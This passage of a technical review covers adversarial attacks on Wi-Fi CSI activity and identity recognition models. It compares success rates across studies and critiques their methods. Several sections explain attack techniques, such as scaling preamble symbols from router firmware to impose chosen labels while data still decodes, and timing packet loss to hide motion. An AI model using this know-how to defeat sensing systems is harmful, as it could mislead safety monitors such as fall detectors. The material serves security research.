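The last two conditions have the same number of packets, about ten per second, so the difference of 11.5 points comes from when the packets arrived. A coefficient of variation of 3 means that the intervals between packets, 100 ms on average, have a standard deviation of 300 ms. Most packets come in clusters, and long stretches of the four-second window contain no packets. This difference is the best available evidence that bursts affect predictions as well as spectrograms. The paper's recordings of everyday traffic were less bursty.

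Accuracy held up surprisingly well with regular timing. Ten packets per second can only capture swings slower than 5 Hz, yet the activities included walking, running and boxing. The model probably relied on properties that change little when packets are lost, such as the average amplitude on each subcarrier and how widely it varies. In the CSI-BERT2 paper, both stayed nearly the same when the researchers kept only a random subset of the packets from one second.

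The way FuseFi divided its data may also have helped. It cut each two-minute recording into 30 windows and randomly assigned them to training or testing, so the model could learn what a particular person looked like in a particular recording. When FuseFi tested the full two-band system on people absent from training, accuracy dropped from 96.9% to 41.6%. The thinning experiment did not include new people, so the tolerance to 90% loss may not hold for them either.

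The two groups disagree about whether the pattern of loss is useful. The CSI-BERT2 paper notes that a person blocking the direct path can cause packets to fail, so the gaps may carry information about the room. FuseFi withholds the mask from the part of the network that learns, because in ordinary traffic the gaps mostly reflect what the devices are doing. Adding the mask back reduced accuracy. Security is another argument for withholding it, since anyone who can cause gaps can influence a model that learns from them.

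Loss can also last for seconds. *Multi-Station WiFi CSI Sensing Framework Robust to Station-wise Feature Missingness* studies rooms where several devices, called stations, send packets to one access point and some of them stop sending. Eight stations stood around an office, and a model estimated the position of one person walking back and forth along a 3.4-metre range. The stations almost never stopped sending, so the researchers simulated this by setting a station's input to zero.

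An ordinary model trained on a tenth of the labelled data had a typical error of about 0.94 metres when only one station remained, compared with 0.98 metres for always guessing the middle of the range. When the researchers also zeroed each station's data with probability one half during training, the error with one station fell to about 0.56 metres. Their full method also pre-trains the network to give similar internal features whichever stations are present. Still using a tenth of the labels, it had an error of 0.43 metres with one station, 0.17 with four and 0.14 with all eight.

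The study also found that the raw inputs were ordered by the person's position when all stations were present, but began to cluster by which stations were missing as stations disappeared. Loss therefore changed an ordinary model's input more than the person's movement did. The features from the pre-trained network kept the order of positions, though somewhat more loosely.

A learned repair that reconstructed the silent stations from the others brought no improvement. Its errors match those of the unrepaired model to four decimal places in every condition the paper lists for both. This is odd for a method that changes the input and may point to a fault in the test, so the result is weak evidence against repair. The paper's stronger objection is that interpolating across several seconds of silence would create a false signal, for the same reason that interpolation fails across a 150 ms burst.

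### Fewer packets as a defence

Packet loss can help prevent unwanted sensing. *Conservative Interference Injection to Minimize Wi-Fi Sensing Privacy Risks and Bandwidth Loss* (Sharma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an eavesdropper who infers what a person types from how hand movements change CSI. As a defence, another device sends ping packets, short messages normally used to check a connection. These packets keep the channel busy, so fewer of the eavesdropper's sensing packets get through. To predict the reduction, the researchers extended Bianchi's model, a standard mathematical description of how Wi-Fi devices compete for the channel.

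The defence works best if the sensing it targets needs a higher packet rate than the sensing users want to keep. Sharma and colleagues give required rates of 189 packets per second for typing, 129 for running, 63 for walking and 33 for detecting presence. By these figures, limiting the channel to 100 packets per second would obscure keystrokes but leave walking detectable. The rates correspond to one packet per coherence time, the period over which the channel stays roughly the same, and are guides rather than sharp limits. The 2f rule gives a higher rate for walking, about 107 packets per second at 5 GHz for someone moving directly away from both devices at 1.5 m/s.

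In experiments on ordinary commercial hardware, the defence raised the chance of evading keystroke recognition by around 70%. The pings also take channel time from other users, so the paper's aim is to find the smallest amount of interference that is still effective. An eavesdropper who controls both ends of a sensing link might respond by moving to another channel, since the pings crowd only the channel they are sent on.

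### When an attacker chooses the packets

The ping defence lowers the packet rate without selecting particular packets. *WiFi Interference-Based Adversarial Attacks on NTC Using CSI Sensing* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is closer to an attack in purpose. It used interference against models that infer the type of network traffic from CSI, and varied the frequencies and traffic type of the interference. Attacks on the preamble also cause some packet loss, but as a side effect. I found no experiment in which an attacker chose which packets a Wi-Fi sensing system would lose.

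Tests with random packet loss don't show the most an attacker could change a prediction by choosing which packets are lost. Random and chosen losses can have very different effects even on a simple fall detector. Suppose the detector gives every packet a score, counts lost packets as zero, and reports a fall if the scores add up to more than zero. In a recording of 3,000 packets, the 150 packets during the fall score 0.02 each and the other 2,850 score −0.001 each. The total is 3 − 2.85 = 0.15, so the detector reports the fall.

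The detector misses the fall if at least 15 of the fall's packets are lost. When 150 packets, or 5% of the total, are lost at random, about seven or eight come from the fall, and the detector still works in more than 99% of cases. A single burst of 150 lost packets at a random position causes a miss about 10% of the time, provided the fall is not near either end of the recording. An attacker who removes exactly the 150 packets from the fall succeeds every time, and the detector's total drops to −2.85.

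The attacker in this example has to know when the fall happens, which is difficult in real time. Repetitive motion can be hidden just by timing the packet losses to match its cycle. At 1,000 packets per second, a 35 Hz swing in amplitude repeats about every 28.6 packets. If only one packet gets through per cycle, always at the same point in the swing, the receiver measures almost the same amplitude each time and the walker looks motionless. Random loss at the same rate, 96.5%, leaves values from every part of the swing, so the amplitude still varies. Parts of a real body move at different and changing speeds, so the attack would probably weaken the traces of motion rather than erase them.

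A hostile transmitter could do this without jamming, by sending its packets on that schedule. The low rate would not necessarily expose it, since the web browsing that Yin and colleagues recorded averaged fewer than 35 packets per second.

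## How small amplitude noise changes features and predictions

Amplitude noise changes the CSI from each packet but leaves the packets in place. The harm depends more on the noise's pattern than on its size, as a single spectrogram segment shows. The segment has 256 amplitudes, with a static level of 1 and a swing of ±0.2 at 35 Hz caused by a person walking. A perturbation 20 dB below the signal has a hundredth of the segment's energy.

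Random noise with an independent value for each packet spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. The jitter in the stress test by Yilmaz and colleagues is of this kind. The walker's trace stands about 24 dB above this noise floor (ignoring the taper), and the noise typically changes its strength by 4 or 5%. If the same energy goes into a single 35 Hz wave, the wave has an amplitude of 0.14. When its peaks coincide with the troughs of the walker's swing, it removes 71% of the trace, which is 16 times (the square root of 256) the typical effect of the random noise.

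### Why the gap grows with the input

The same square root gave the earlier figure of 1/900 for a WiMANS window, and it appears in any linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds the products to a constant. It picks one label if the total, called the score, is positive and the other if it is negative:

s = w·x + b

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Let ε be the length of δ. The change is ε‖w‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ and w, so it is largest when the two point the same way:

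largest change = ε‖w‖

For random noise, write δ = εu, where u has length 1 and every direction is equally likely. The squares of u's d components add up to 1, and the components are alike on average, so the average square of each is 1/d. No direction is special, so the same holds for the component of u along w. Its root-mean-square size is 1/√d, which gives

typical random change = ε‖w‖/√d

A perturbation in the worst direction therefore moves the score √d times as far as typical random noise of the same energy. An NTU-Fi window has 3 × 114 × 250 = 85,500 amplitudes, so √d is about 292, or 49 dB. For a linear classifier with that many inputs, an optimised perturbation 40 dB below the CSI moves the score as far as typical random noise with 8.5 times the energy of the CSI.

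*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reaches a similar result by limiting the change to each input instead of the total energy. If every weight is +1 or −1 and each amplitude can change by at most 0.001, an attacker who matches the sign of every weight moves the NTU-Fi score by 85.5. Random signs typically move it by 0.29.

The factor √d compares how far the score moves, so it does not translate directly into success rates. In a worked example with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that a linear classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. The factor is below √2,500 = 50 because, in this example, random noise may change the label only 1% of the time. About 1% of random draws push the score towards the boundary by more than 2.3 times the typical amount, which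 lowers the expected factor to about 21.

### Where deep networks depart from this model

A deep network's boundaries can curve, so the direction to the nearest boundary may change along the way. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to curved boundaries and to attackers who can use only some directions. If an attacker can search only m randomly chosen dimensions out of d, the smallest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as it would be for an unrestricted attacker. Setting m = 1 gives random noise, and m = d gives the unrestricted attack.

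Their proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat over the distance the perturbation covers. This condition is strictest for random noise, which has to travel furthest to reach the boundary. For an input the size of NTU-Fi's, the boundary's radius of curvature would have to be more than 400,000 times the distance from the window to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image classifiers, with m between d and d/100. The average perturbation was within 10% of the prediction in every case, but these tests did not include purely random noise.

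Random noise can also affect a network in a way that does not average out. For example, a feature might measure roughness as the average squared difference between consecutive amplitudes. Because squares are never negative, independent noise raises this feature almost every time. For the walker at 1,000 packets per second, noise at 40 dB raises the roughness by about 21%, and noise at 20 dB multiplies it by 22. The logarithm in a spectrogram has a similar effect on nearly empty cells. A network trained on smooth CSI might respond to such noise as if it were vigorous movement. Smoothing the CSI first removes much of the noise, but an attacker can choose a slow pattern that smoothing does not remove.

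### Attacks on five networks

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measured how well optimised noise works against trained networks of five architectures: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes the whole window through fully connected layers; LeNet, a small convolutional network; ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network; a BiLSTM, which processes the window as a sequence in both directions; and TimeSformer, which applies attention across time and subcarriers.

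They trained each architecture on four datasets. NTU-Fi supplied 1,200 windows of six activities and 840 windows of 14 people walking through a laboratory setup. CSI-Bench supplied 22,636 windows of five activities and 11,485 windows of five people, with smaller windows of 56 × 250 = 14,000 amplitudes. On clean data, the networks reached a macro-F1 of at least 97% for identifying people, 92.6 to 98.9% for recognizing activities on NTU-Fi, and 76.5 to 94.6% for recognizing activities on CSI-Bench.

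The white-box attack calculates which small change to the window most increases the network's error, takes a step in that direction and scales the perturbation back to the energy limit. It repeats this 100 times, shortening the steps when progress stalls, and makes several attempts from random starting points. The transfer attack is the black-box attack described earlier, with a substitute trained on the same dataset as the target. The researchers tested universal perturbations only at 10 dB.

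Average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | NTU-Fi activities | NTU-Fi identity | CSI-Bench activities | CSI-Bench identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, 40 dB | 3.0 | 0.4 | 13.2 | 0.1 |
| White-box, 20 dB | 34.5 | 1.0 | 47.7 | 0.2 |
| White-box, 10 dB | 58.9 | 11.4 | 59.2 | 1.4 |
| White-box, 5 dB | 64.8 | 17.6 | 69.4 | 13.4 |
| Transfer, 40 dB | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Transfer, 20 dB | 2.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
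| Transfer, 10 dB | 7.7 | 1.4 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Transfer, 5 dB | 14.5 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 0.1 |
| Universal, 10 dB | 44.7 | 0.4 | 46.4 | 5.5 |

These figures average over all five architectures and over attacks with and without physical constraints, so unconstrained attacks on activities succeeded more often than the table's averages. Results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points for white-box success on NTU-Fi activities at 20 dB.

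Much of this variation comes from the architecture. Averaged over the four perturbation levels, white-box attacks on NTU-Fi activities succeeded 60.6% of the time against TimeSformer, 57.8% against ResNet-18, 45.6% against LeNet, 33.3% against the BiLSTM and 4.2% against the MLP. The MLP is the largest of the five or tied for largest, with 11 to 96 million parameters depending on the dataset. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that robustness does not rise steadily with size and that simple architectures resist attack better.

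The MLP's 4.2% white-box success rate is probably too low, though. Transfer attacks succeeded against it 7.5% of the time on the same task, averaged over the same four levels. A white-box attacker could have used those perturbations too, so a thorough search should have done at least as well. Universal perturbations at 10 dB succeeded 34.3% of the time, but that comparison is looser because their energy limit depends on the average window, so weak windows get a relatively stronger perturbation. Most likely, the white-box search often got stuck on the MLP, which may partly explain the model's apparent robustness.

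### Activities and identities

Identification resisted attack far better than activity recognition, partly because only the attacks on identification were targeted. The effect of targeting is limited on CSI-Bench, because the white-box attack tried up to five wrong identities per window. The dataset has only five people, so the attack tried all four wrong identities.

If reaching any one of the four target identities counted as a success, the attack was untargeted in practice and the rates are directly comparable. If the score averages over the four targets, a window that the attacker can push to only one wrong identity counts as a quarter of a success. In that case, the 1.4% at 10 dB would mean that the attack changed the identity in at most 5.6% of windows, still far below the 59.2% for activities. At 5 dB the upper bound would be 53.6%, against 69.4% for activities, so it is much less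 certain that identification resists the attack better than activity recognition does.

The networks may also have separated people by something more stable than their movement. For example, if each person's recordings come from a separate session, the static part of the channel could help identify them. That would put windows further from the boundary and explain the near-perfect clean scores, but the benchmark does not test this.

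### Perturbations that resemble a radio channel

An unconstrained attack can raise one amplitude and lower the next in a way that a natural radio channel would not. Neighbouring subcarriers usually fade together because reflections in a room arrive at nearly the same time. People move too slowly to change the channel much from one packet to the next, and nearby antennas receive some of the same reflections. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes built these regularities into a projection step that adjusts the perturbation after each update.

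The projection first spreads the perturbation over frequency. It replaces the value on each subcarrier with a weighted sum over all subcarriers. In one version, the weight between subcarriers i and j is

Cᵢⱼ = exp(−(2πτ|fᵢ − fⱼ|)²)

where f is the subcarrier's frequency and τ is the delay spread, a measure of how widely the reflections' arrival times vary. With τ = 50 nanoseconds, a plausible value for a room, and subcarriers 312.5 kHz apart, the weight is 0.99 for the nearest neighbour and 0.38 for a subcarrier ten places away. A spike on one subcarrier becomes a broad bump.

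The next operation smooths the perturbation over time with a bell-shaped curve, so a change to one packet spreads to the packets around it. To make the perturbation vary across antennas the way clean CSI does, the projection estimates the antennas' covariance matrix R from clean CSI, factors it as R = LLᴴ, and applies L to the perturbation's values across the antennas. Finally, it scales the result to the energy limit. The attack also includes the MMD penalty described earlier.

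These constraints made attacks on activity recognition less successful. Average white-box success fell from 53.5% to 27.1% on NTU-Fi and from 75.4% to 19.3% on CSI-Bench. Transfer attack success fell from 8.8% to 3.5% on NTU-Fi and from 14.4% to 5.0% on CSI-Bench, and universal attack success fell from 59.1% to 30.3% and from 72.3% to 20.5%, respectively. Perturbations also took longer to compute. Against the BiLSTM on CSI-Bench activities, the time per perturbation rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds, while success dropped from 98.4% to 30.3%.

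The formula from Fawzi and colleagues helps explain the drop. Smoothing leaves the attacker fewer independent directions, and with 1% of them left, the smallest successful perturbation would be ten times as long, or 20 dB stronger. But the formula assumes that the remaining directions are random. Human movement also changes CSI smoothly, so a network that recognises activities is probably sensitive to many of these directions. A smooth attack may therefore need less energy than the formula predicts.

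The constrained search may also be weaker than the physical constraints require. The published update rule applies the projection to the whole accumulated perturbation at every step, so it smooths the early changes repeatedly. A true projection would not change a perturbation that already meets the constraints.

On CSI-Bench identification, white-box success rose from 2.2% to 5.4% when the researchers added the constraints. The unconstrained attacker could also have used every constrained perturbation within the energy limit, so the unconstrained search must have missed some that worked. The measured success rates are therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker with full access to the CSI could achieve, although Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call their digital attack a strict upper bound on disruption.

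### Gesture recognition

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported higher success rates with perturbations that appear much smaller in *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*. They attacked a convolutional network on two public datasets. SignFi contains 276 sign-language gestures recorded in a laboratory and a home, and Widar contains six hand gestures made by three people. Each window has 200 × 30 × 3 = 18,000 values. The traffic recordings mentioned earlier come from a separate paper.

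For the white-box tests on SignFi, Yin and colleagues set the perturbation's power to 0.05% of the signal's, or 33 dB below it. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every amplitude by the same amount in the direction that increases the error, succeeded 61.4% of the time. Projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps, reached 89.5% with three. DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the boundaries between classes as flat and moves towards the nearest one, reached 91.2%. Gaussian noise of the same power did not reduce the network's accuracy. The highest white-box success rate in the study was 97.0%.

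Targeted attacks worked too. On Widar, the researchers tried to make the network label every gesture as drawing the letter O. At about 32 dB, projected gradient descent succeeded 78.8% of the time and the fast gradient sign method 21%.

The black-box attacks used universal perturbations. In the first test, the attacker knew the set of signs and the network's architecture and trained a surrogate on recordings from a different building. The two environments differed so much that a network trained in one recognised fewer than 10% of clean signs from the other. Yet at 17 dB, a perturbation computed on home recordings fooled the laboratory network 89.0% of the time, and one computed on laboratory recordings fooled the home network 94.8% of the time. Across all combinations of four architectures for the surrogate and the victim, the average fooling rate was 89.4% at 18 dB.

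In the hardest case, the attacker did not know the gestures. The attacker picked up the signals with a receiver near the system, grouped similar windows with a clustering algorithm, and trained a surrogate to predict each window's group. Universal perturbations from this surrogate succeeded 80% of the time on average on Widar, at strengths up to 15 dB. Varying the number of groups from three to nine made little difference.

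Random Gaussian noise reached 40% in the same experiment, so half of that success rate needed no optimisation. The linear model predicts less damage than this. Noise at 15 dB is only 17 dB stronger than the targeted attack that worked on Widar at 32 dB, whereas the model's factor of √18,000 corresponds to a gap of 43 dB. The noise may well have caused errors through effects such as the added roughness.

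### Why the two studies look so different

Differences in how the studies measure the signal probably explain much of why the gesture network appears far more fragile than the networks in the benchmark. An example waveform in the gesture study has amplitudes between about 0.4 and 1, so the signal's power appears to include the static part of the channel. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes subtract each subcarrier's mean and divide by its standard deviation before the attack, which removes much of the static part.

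In the moving-reflection example, the swing has about a fiftieth of the total energy, so a perturbation 33 dB below the whole signal is 16 dB below the swing, and one 18 dB below the signal is 1 dB below the swing. The universal perturbations in the gesture study may therefore have been nearly as strong as the changes caused by the hands. SignFi also has 276 classes, and an attack counts as successful even if the model confuses a sign with a similar one.

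The attackers in the two studies also had different knowledge:

| Attack | What the attacker knows about the model | Does the attacker know the window? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Everything | Yes | 34.5% and 47.7% on activities at 20 dB |
| Transfer, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Its training data | Yes | 7.7% and 13.0% on activities at 10 dB |
| Universal, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Apparently everything | No | 44.7% and 46.4% on activities at 10 dB |
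| White-box, Yin and colleagues | Everything | Yes | 91.2% at 33 dB |
| Universal, other building and architecture, Yin and colleagues | The set of signs | No | 89.4% on average at 18 dB |
| Universal, unknown gestures, Yin and colleagues | Nothing beyond its input size | No | 80% on average at up to 15 dB |

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes classify their universal attack as black-box. But their formula uses the gradient of the model under attack, so the attacker seems to lack only the current window. The universal attacks in the gesture study are a better test of what an attacker with only an outsider's knowledge can do.

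All six attackers can change every value in the window, and all but the constrained versions can change each value independently. They also don't have to work out when the window starts. A universal pattern has to start when the window does, and both studies add it to windows already cut to length. An attacker facing a continuous stream would have to find the start of the window or design a pattern that works at any offset.

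### Whether stored CSI overstates the danger

Every attack in these two studies changes stored CSI, which may overstate the danger because most attackers would have to act through a radio channel and the receiver's hardware. Some malware could edit the CSI directly, but malware with full control of the sensing device could usually just replace the output label. Perturbing CSI makes more sense for an attacker who can reach the CSI but not the output, for example on the connection between a receiver and a separate computer that runs the model.

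*CSI Simulation* (Bouferroum, Alla et al., 2026) gives direct evidence that editing stored CSI can be an unrealistic way to simulate a radio attacker. The study recorded CSI from six low-cost receivers with and without a jammer, then tried to reproduce the jammed recordings by adding Gaussian noise to the clean ones. The amplitudes were wrong because a receiver's automatic gain control reduces amplification when total power rises, which shrinks the whole channel estimate. Classifiers trained on the simulated data to detect real jamming scored 0.522, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while those trained on real jamming scored 0.967.

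These results matter less for weak perturbations. A perturbation 20 dB below the signal adds about 1% to the signal's power, which should barely affect the gain. Bouferroum and colleagues expect simple addition to be roughly right when interference is very low. Their jammer transmitted random noise, so their measurements do not show how much of an optimised pattern remains after the receiver processes it.

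Receiver hardware can help or hinder an attacker. *Same Signal, Different Story* (Portner, Gringoli and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial receivers and found that activity-recognition models lose much of their accuracy when moved from one to another. Aligning the receivers' gains recovered up to 75% of the lost accuracy. Interference that only changes the gain might therefore cause mistakes in a system without this correction, even if the attacker's pattern does not survive.

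There is also some evidence that attacking through a transmitter requires little extra perturbation. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition*, calculated on recorded channels that their attack on the preamble needed at most 1.9 dB more perturbation than black-box attacks on stored CSI to reach the same success rates.

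Gopalakrishnan and Hailes acknowledge that their constraints are only a proxy for radio conditions. They could not optimise a transmission from end to end because parts of the receiver, such as gain control and synchronisation, do not provide usable gradients. They also have not yet checked their projection against data from real wireless attacks. The fall from 75.4% to 19.3% therefore measures the effect of making a perturbation smooth and does not estimate success over the air.

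A hostile transmitter faces different limits from those the projection imposes. An altered preamble affects all the receiving antennas together, as described earlier, but the transmitter can rescale neighbouring subcarriers by very different factors and change those factors from one packet to the next. The projection smooths away these abrupt changes.

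## Attacks that alter the packet preamble

A receiver does not check the preamble, so an attacker who controls the transmitter can falsify the CSI without tampering with the receiver. Li and colleagues used this to make recognition models output labels chosen in advance. Their attacker controls the firmware of the transmitter, for example a router, and has some clean CSI from public datasets or the target's surroundings.

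### Why scaling a symbol scales the CSI

As described earlier, the attacker's transmitter sends αx instead of the standard training symbol x, where α is a positive number. The signal arrives as αHx + n, and the receiver still divides it by x:

Ĥ′ = (αHx + n)/x = αH + n/x

Apart from the noise, the estimated CSI is α times the correct CSI. The noise stays the same size, so halving the training symbol doubles the noise relative to the CSI.

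Li and colleagues checked the relation with two software radios, which use a computer program to generate and process signals. They changed α on subcarrier 14 every ten seconds and averaged the CSI amplitude at the receiver. The expected values are α times the unaltered amplitude of 1.19.

| α | Expected amplitude | Measured amplitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +9.0% |
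| 1.5 | 1.79 | 1.71 | −4.4% |
| 2 | 2.39 | 2.35 | −1.5% |
| 2.5 | 2.98 | 2.96 | −0.7% |
| 3 | 3.58 | 3.59 | +0.3% |

The fit is good. Noise may explain the excess at 0.5, where the signal is weakest, but not the shortfall at 1.5, which may come from a small change in the channel or the receiver's gain between time slots. In another run, the researchers tripled the symbol on each subcarrier in turn, and the CSI rose on that subcarrier, so an attacker can alter the CSI on individual subcarriers.

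### What happens to the data

The receiver also uses the false estimate to decode the rest of the packet. If the transmitter leaves a data symbol u unscaled, the receiver recovers, ignoring noise,

Hu/(αH) = u/α

The simplest Wi-Fi modulations carry data only in the phase, which a positive α does not change. Faster modulations also use the amplitude. In 16-QAM, for example, each of a symbol's two components is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the receiver picks the nearest of these values. With α = 1.36, a transmitted 3 becomes 2.2, which is still nearer to 3 than to 1, but a little noise can push it below 2, and the receiver then picks 1.

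Even without noise, the receiver reads all four values correctly only if α is between 0.5 and 1.5. For 64-QAM, which has eight values per component, the range narrows to about 0.83 to 1.17. Error correction can fix errors on a few subcarriers, so the receiver may still decode a packet when one factor is outside the range.

Li and colleagues restrict α to between 0.5 and 3. The lower bound keeps the training symbols from changing sign, and the upper bound is meant to prevent decoding failures. In their simulations, packet and bit errors increased as α fell from 1 to 0.05. They did not simulate values above 1, although 3 is well outside the safe range for 16-QAM.

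An attacker can avoid most of this damage by scaling the data as well. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting*, multiplied the training and data symbols on each subcarrier by the same factor:

H(αu)/(αH) = u

The factor cancels, so the message decodes normally while the CSI remains false. *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* applies the same idea to phase. Its transmitter rotates each subcarrier by an angle that stays constant for the whole packet, and the researchers measured no loss of throughput. Falsifying CSI therefore need not disrupt communication, although a subcarrier transmitted at lower power becomes more sensitive to noise.

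### One pattern for many windows

An attacker cannot know what a person will do next, so Li and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each target label. They adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack, a method from image recognition that searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. If the network gives label i the score Zᵢ, the attack on target t minimises

‖δ‖ + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −ξ)

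The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's score overtakes its strongest rival, until the target leads by ξ. The weight c balances the two terms. The algorithm raises c when the target label does not win and lowers it when it does. (The published formula for untargeted attacks has a minus sign that would reward correct answers. This is presumably a misprint, given the results.)

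The method produces a change δ to add to the CSI, but an altered preamble can only multiply it. The algorithm therefore converts each value into a factor:

α = (x + δ)/x

Here x is the CSI amplitude. An amplitude of 0.8 and a change of 0.04 give α = 1.05. The algorithm updates the factors after each training window and stops when a large enough share of the windows receives the target label.

The size limit is ‖δ‖/‖x‖ ≤ 0.05. If all 52 subcarriers have amplitude 1, the 36% change to a single subcarrier mentioned earlier uses the entire limit, because 0.05 × √52 = 0.36. The scaling bounds of 0.5 and 3 therefore restrict only changes to weak subcarriers. For example, tripling one subcarrier fits within the size limit only if its amplitude is below about 18% of the root-mean-square amplitude.

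However, the 0.05 limit probably does not apply to the finished pattern. The published algorithm applies the limit to each update and measures that update from CSI that already includes earlier changes. If the updates accumulate, as a universal pattern seems to require, the total can exceed 0.05. Li and colleagues do not report the size of the patterns they transmitted.

To make the patterns robust, the researchers recorded CSI in the rooms at different times of day with nobody present. Each training step added a randomly chosen recording to the window, so the optimisation favoured factors that still worked when the channel varied. They also simulated hardware imperfections with Gaussian noise.

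### Fixed and changing factors

The effect of the attack depends on whether α stays the same from packet to packet. A constant factor scales the static part of the channel and the swings equally. It changes the relative strength of the subcarriers but creates no new movement. This could still fool a model that relies on the average amplitude of each subcarrier, as the FuseFi model probably did.

Varying the factor α over time can imitate motion. If the static level is 1, then α = 1 + 0.07 cos(2πft) uses about all of the 0.05 limit and creates a false swing of ±0.07, roughly a third of the walker's swing in the earlier example. At this experiment's rate of 50 packets per second, the false swing can have any frequency up to 25 Hz.

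The notation in the paper allows a factor that is constant or one that changes over a window. Li and colleagues argue that their attack needs no synchronisation because the altered symbols are part of the packet. This is true for a constant factor, but a changing one also has to start when the window does. Kim and colleagues interpret the method as using a changing factor, and say the attacker must know, among other things, the window's duration, its length in samples and the sampling rate.

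### Results over the air

The transmitter and receiver were software radios two metres apart and one metre above the floor. The transmitter sent 50 packets per second at 5.5 GHz, and the receiver estimated CSI on 52 subcarriers. Over three months, 35 volunteers (15 in an apartment, 15 in an office and 5 on a balcony) kicked, pushed, raised their arms, sat, squatted and walked. Their 19,620 clean samples were used to train a convolutional network with a recurrent layer to recognise activities and a purely convolutional one to identify people.

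The researchers then transmitted the altered preambles while volunteers repeated the activities. They collected 1,600 samples for activity recognition and 1,250 for identification. Targeted success is the share of these samples that received the label the attacker chose.

| | Activity | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 96.57% | 94.85% |
| Target label without attack | 0.58% | 1.02% |
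| Targeted success on stored CSI | nearly 100% | 98.63% |
| Targeted success over the air, average | 90.47% | 83.83% |
| Apartment | 91.75% | 84.56% |
| Office | 88.01% | 89.03% |
| Balcony | 91.67% | 77.9% |

The attack's success rate was about 10 percentage points lower for activities and 15 lower for identities over a real radio link than on stored CSI, so tests on stored data overstated its success only moderately. This helps answer the question that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's constrained attacks left open, although the attacker here knew the model and had data from the same rooms.

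The untargeted results, 89.83% for activities and 86.33% for identities, come only from stored CSI. They measure the fall in accuracy, so they cannot exceed the accuracy without an attack. Because of this limit, a targeted attack can appear more successful than an untargeted one, even though it is normally harder.

The identity average weights each room equally, although the balcony had only five people. Weighting each person equally would raise it to about 85.5%. Success also varied between people, and for one person in the apartment the attack imposed the chosen identity only slightly more than 60% of the time. These individual figures are rough, because each of the 35 identities would have only about 36 samples if the 1,250 samples were spread evenly.

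Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results to similarities between people's bodies, and between activities such as squatting and sitting. This explanation may not be right, because similar windows should lie closer to the boundary between their labels and so be easier to push across it. A pattern shared by all windows might have trouble separating labels that are close together, but the paper does not test this.

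A smaller experiment with five people in the apartment compared ways of computing the pattern. The Carlini–Wagner version succeeded 93.45% of the time, and the fast gradient sign method 64.08%. The Carlini–Wagner version also succeeded 86.81% of the time against a transformer, so the white-box attack does not depend on one type of network.

### When the attacker lacks the model

Li and colleagues also tested patterns computed on a substitute model. In one case, the substitute and the target had the same architecture, but the substitute was trained on data from eight people and the target on data from two different people. In the remaining cases, the substitute was a network with three convolutional layers and the target had a different architecture.

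| Difference between substitute and target | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Different people in the training data | 65.98% |
| Target has two convolutional layers instead of three | 49.05% |
| Target is an LSTM, a recurrent network | 27.17% |
| Target is a transformer | 20.01% |

Chance for six classes is 16.7%, although the paper gives 18%. The attack clearly transfers to new training data and to a similar network, but there is little sign that the attacker has any control over the label the transformer assigns.

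The targeted success rate without an attack is only 0.58%, which suggests that the tests exclude samples whose true label is already the target. Each remaining sample has five wrong labels, so if a perturbation always caused an error and the errors were spread evenly, 20% of samples would receive the target label. The transformer result could therefore come from disruption alone, which would be enough only for an untargeted attack. The LSTM result may reflect some control over the label, but not much.

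It is also unclear whether these tests took place over the air. Li and colleagues compare the black-box rates with a white-box rate of 98%, which is closer to their results on stored CSI than to their over-the-air rate of 90.47%. If the black-box tests used stored data too, a real radio link would probably lower the rates further.

### How noticeable the attack is

The rise in packet loss from 14.24% to 16.23% means about 812 lost packets instead of 712 over 100 seconds. The attack destroyed roughly 2.3% of the packets that would otherwise have arrived. Wi-Fi devices normally resend lost packets, so most users would probably not notice such a small increase.

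This comparison is limited, however, because the link had a poor baseline, losing 14% of packets over two metres. The transmitter's low power may partly explain this loss: it was −28.25 dBm, or about 1.5 microwatts, compared with roughly 100 milliwatts for a typical home router. A strong link would usually carry denser modulations, which tolerate less distortion of the channel estimate. A router that responds by switching to a slower modulation might keep packet loss low but slow the user's download. The paper reports no throughput over the air, so "unnoticeable" is a fair description only of the packet loss on this one link.

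### Earlier attacks and ordinary routers

Li and colleagues claim too much when they describe their attack as the first physical one on Wi-Fi sensing based on deep learning. Han and colleagues credit a 2022 jamming attack by Jianwei Liu and colleagues as the first physical attack on Wi-Fi activity recognition, and other interference-based attacks also came before Li and colleagues' attack.

Xiao and colleagues had already derived the relation Ĥ = αH and used the preamble method over the air against neural networks that estimate a device's location. In their attack, a malicious device falsifies its position, for example to appear inside an area where it may connect. The device cannot measure the CSI that the access point will calculate from its packets, so it optimises α using the channel from the access point, which is similar. It keeps every factor in α between 0.85 and 1.15 and penalises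 large jumps between neighbouring subcarriers.

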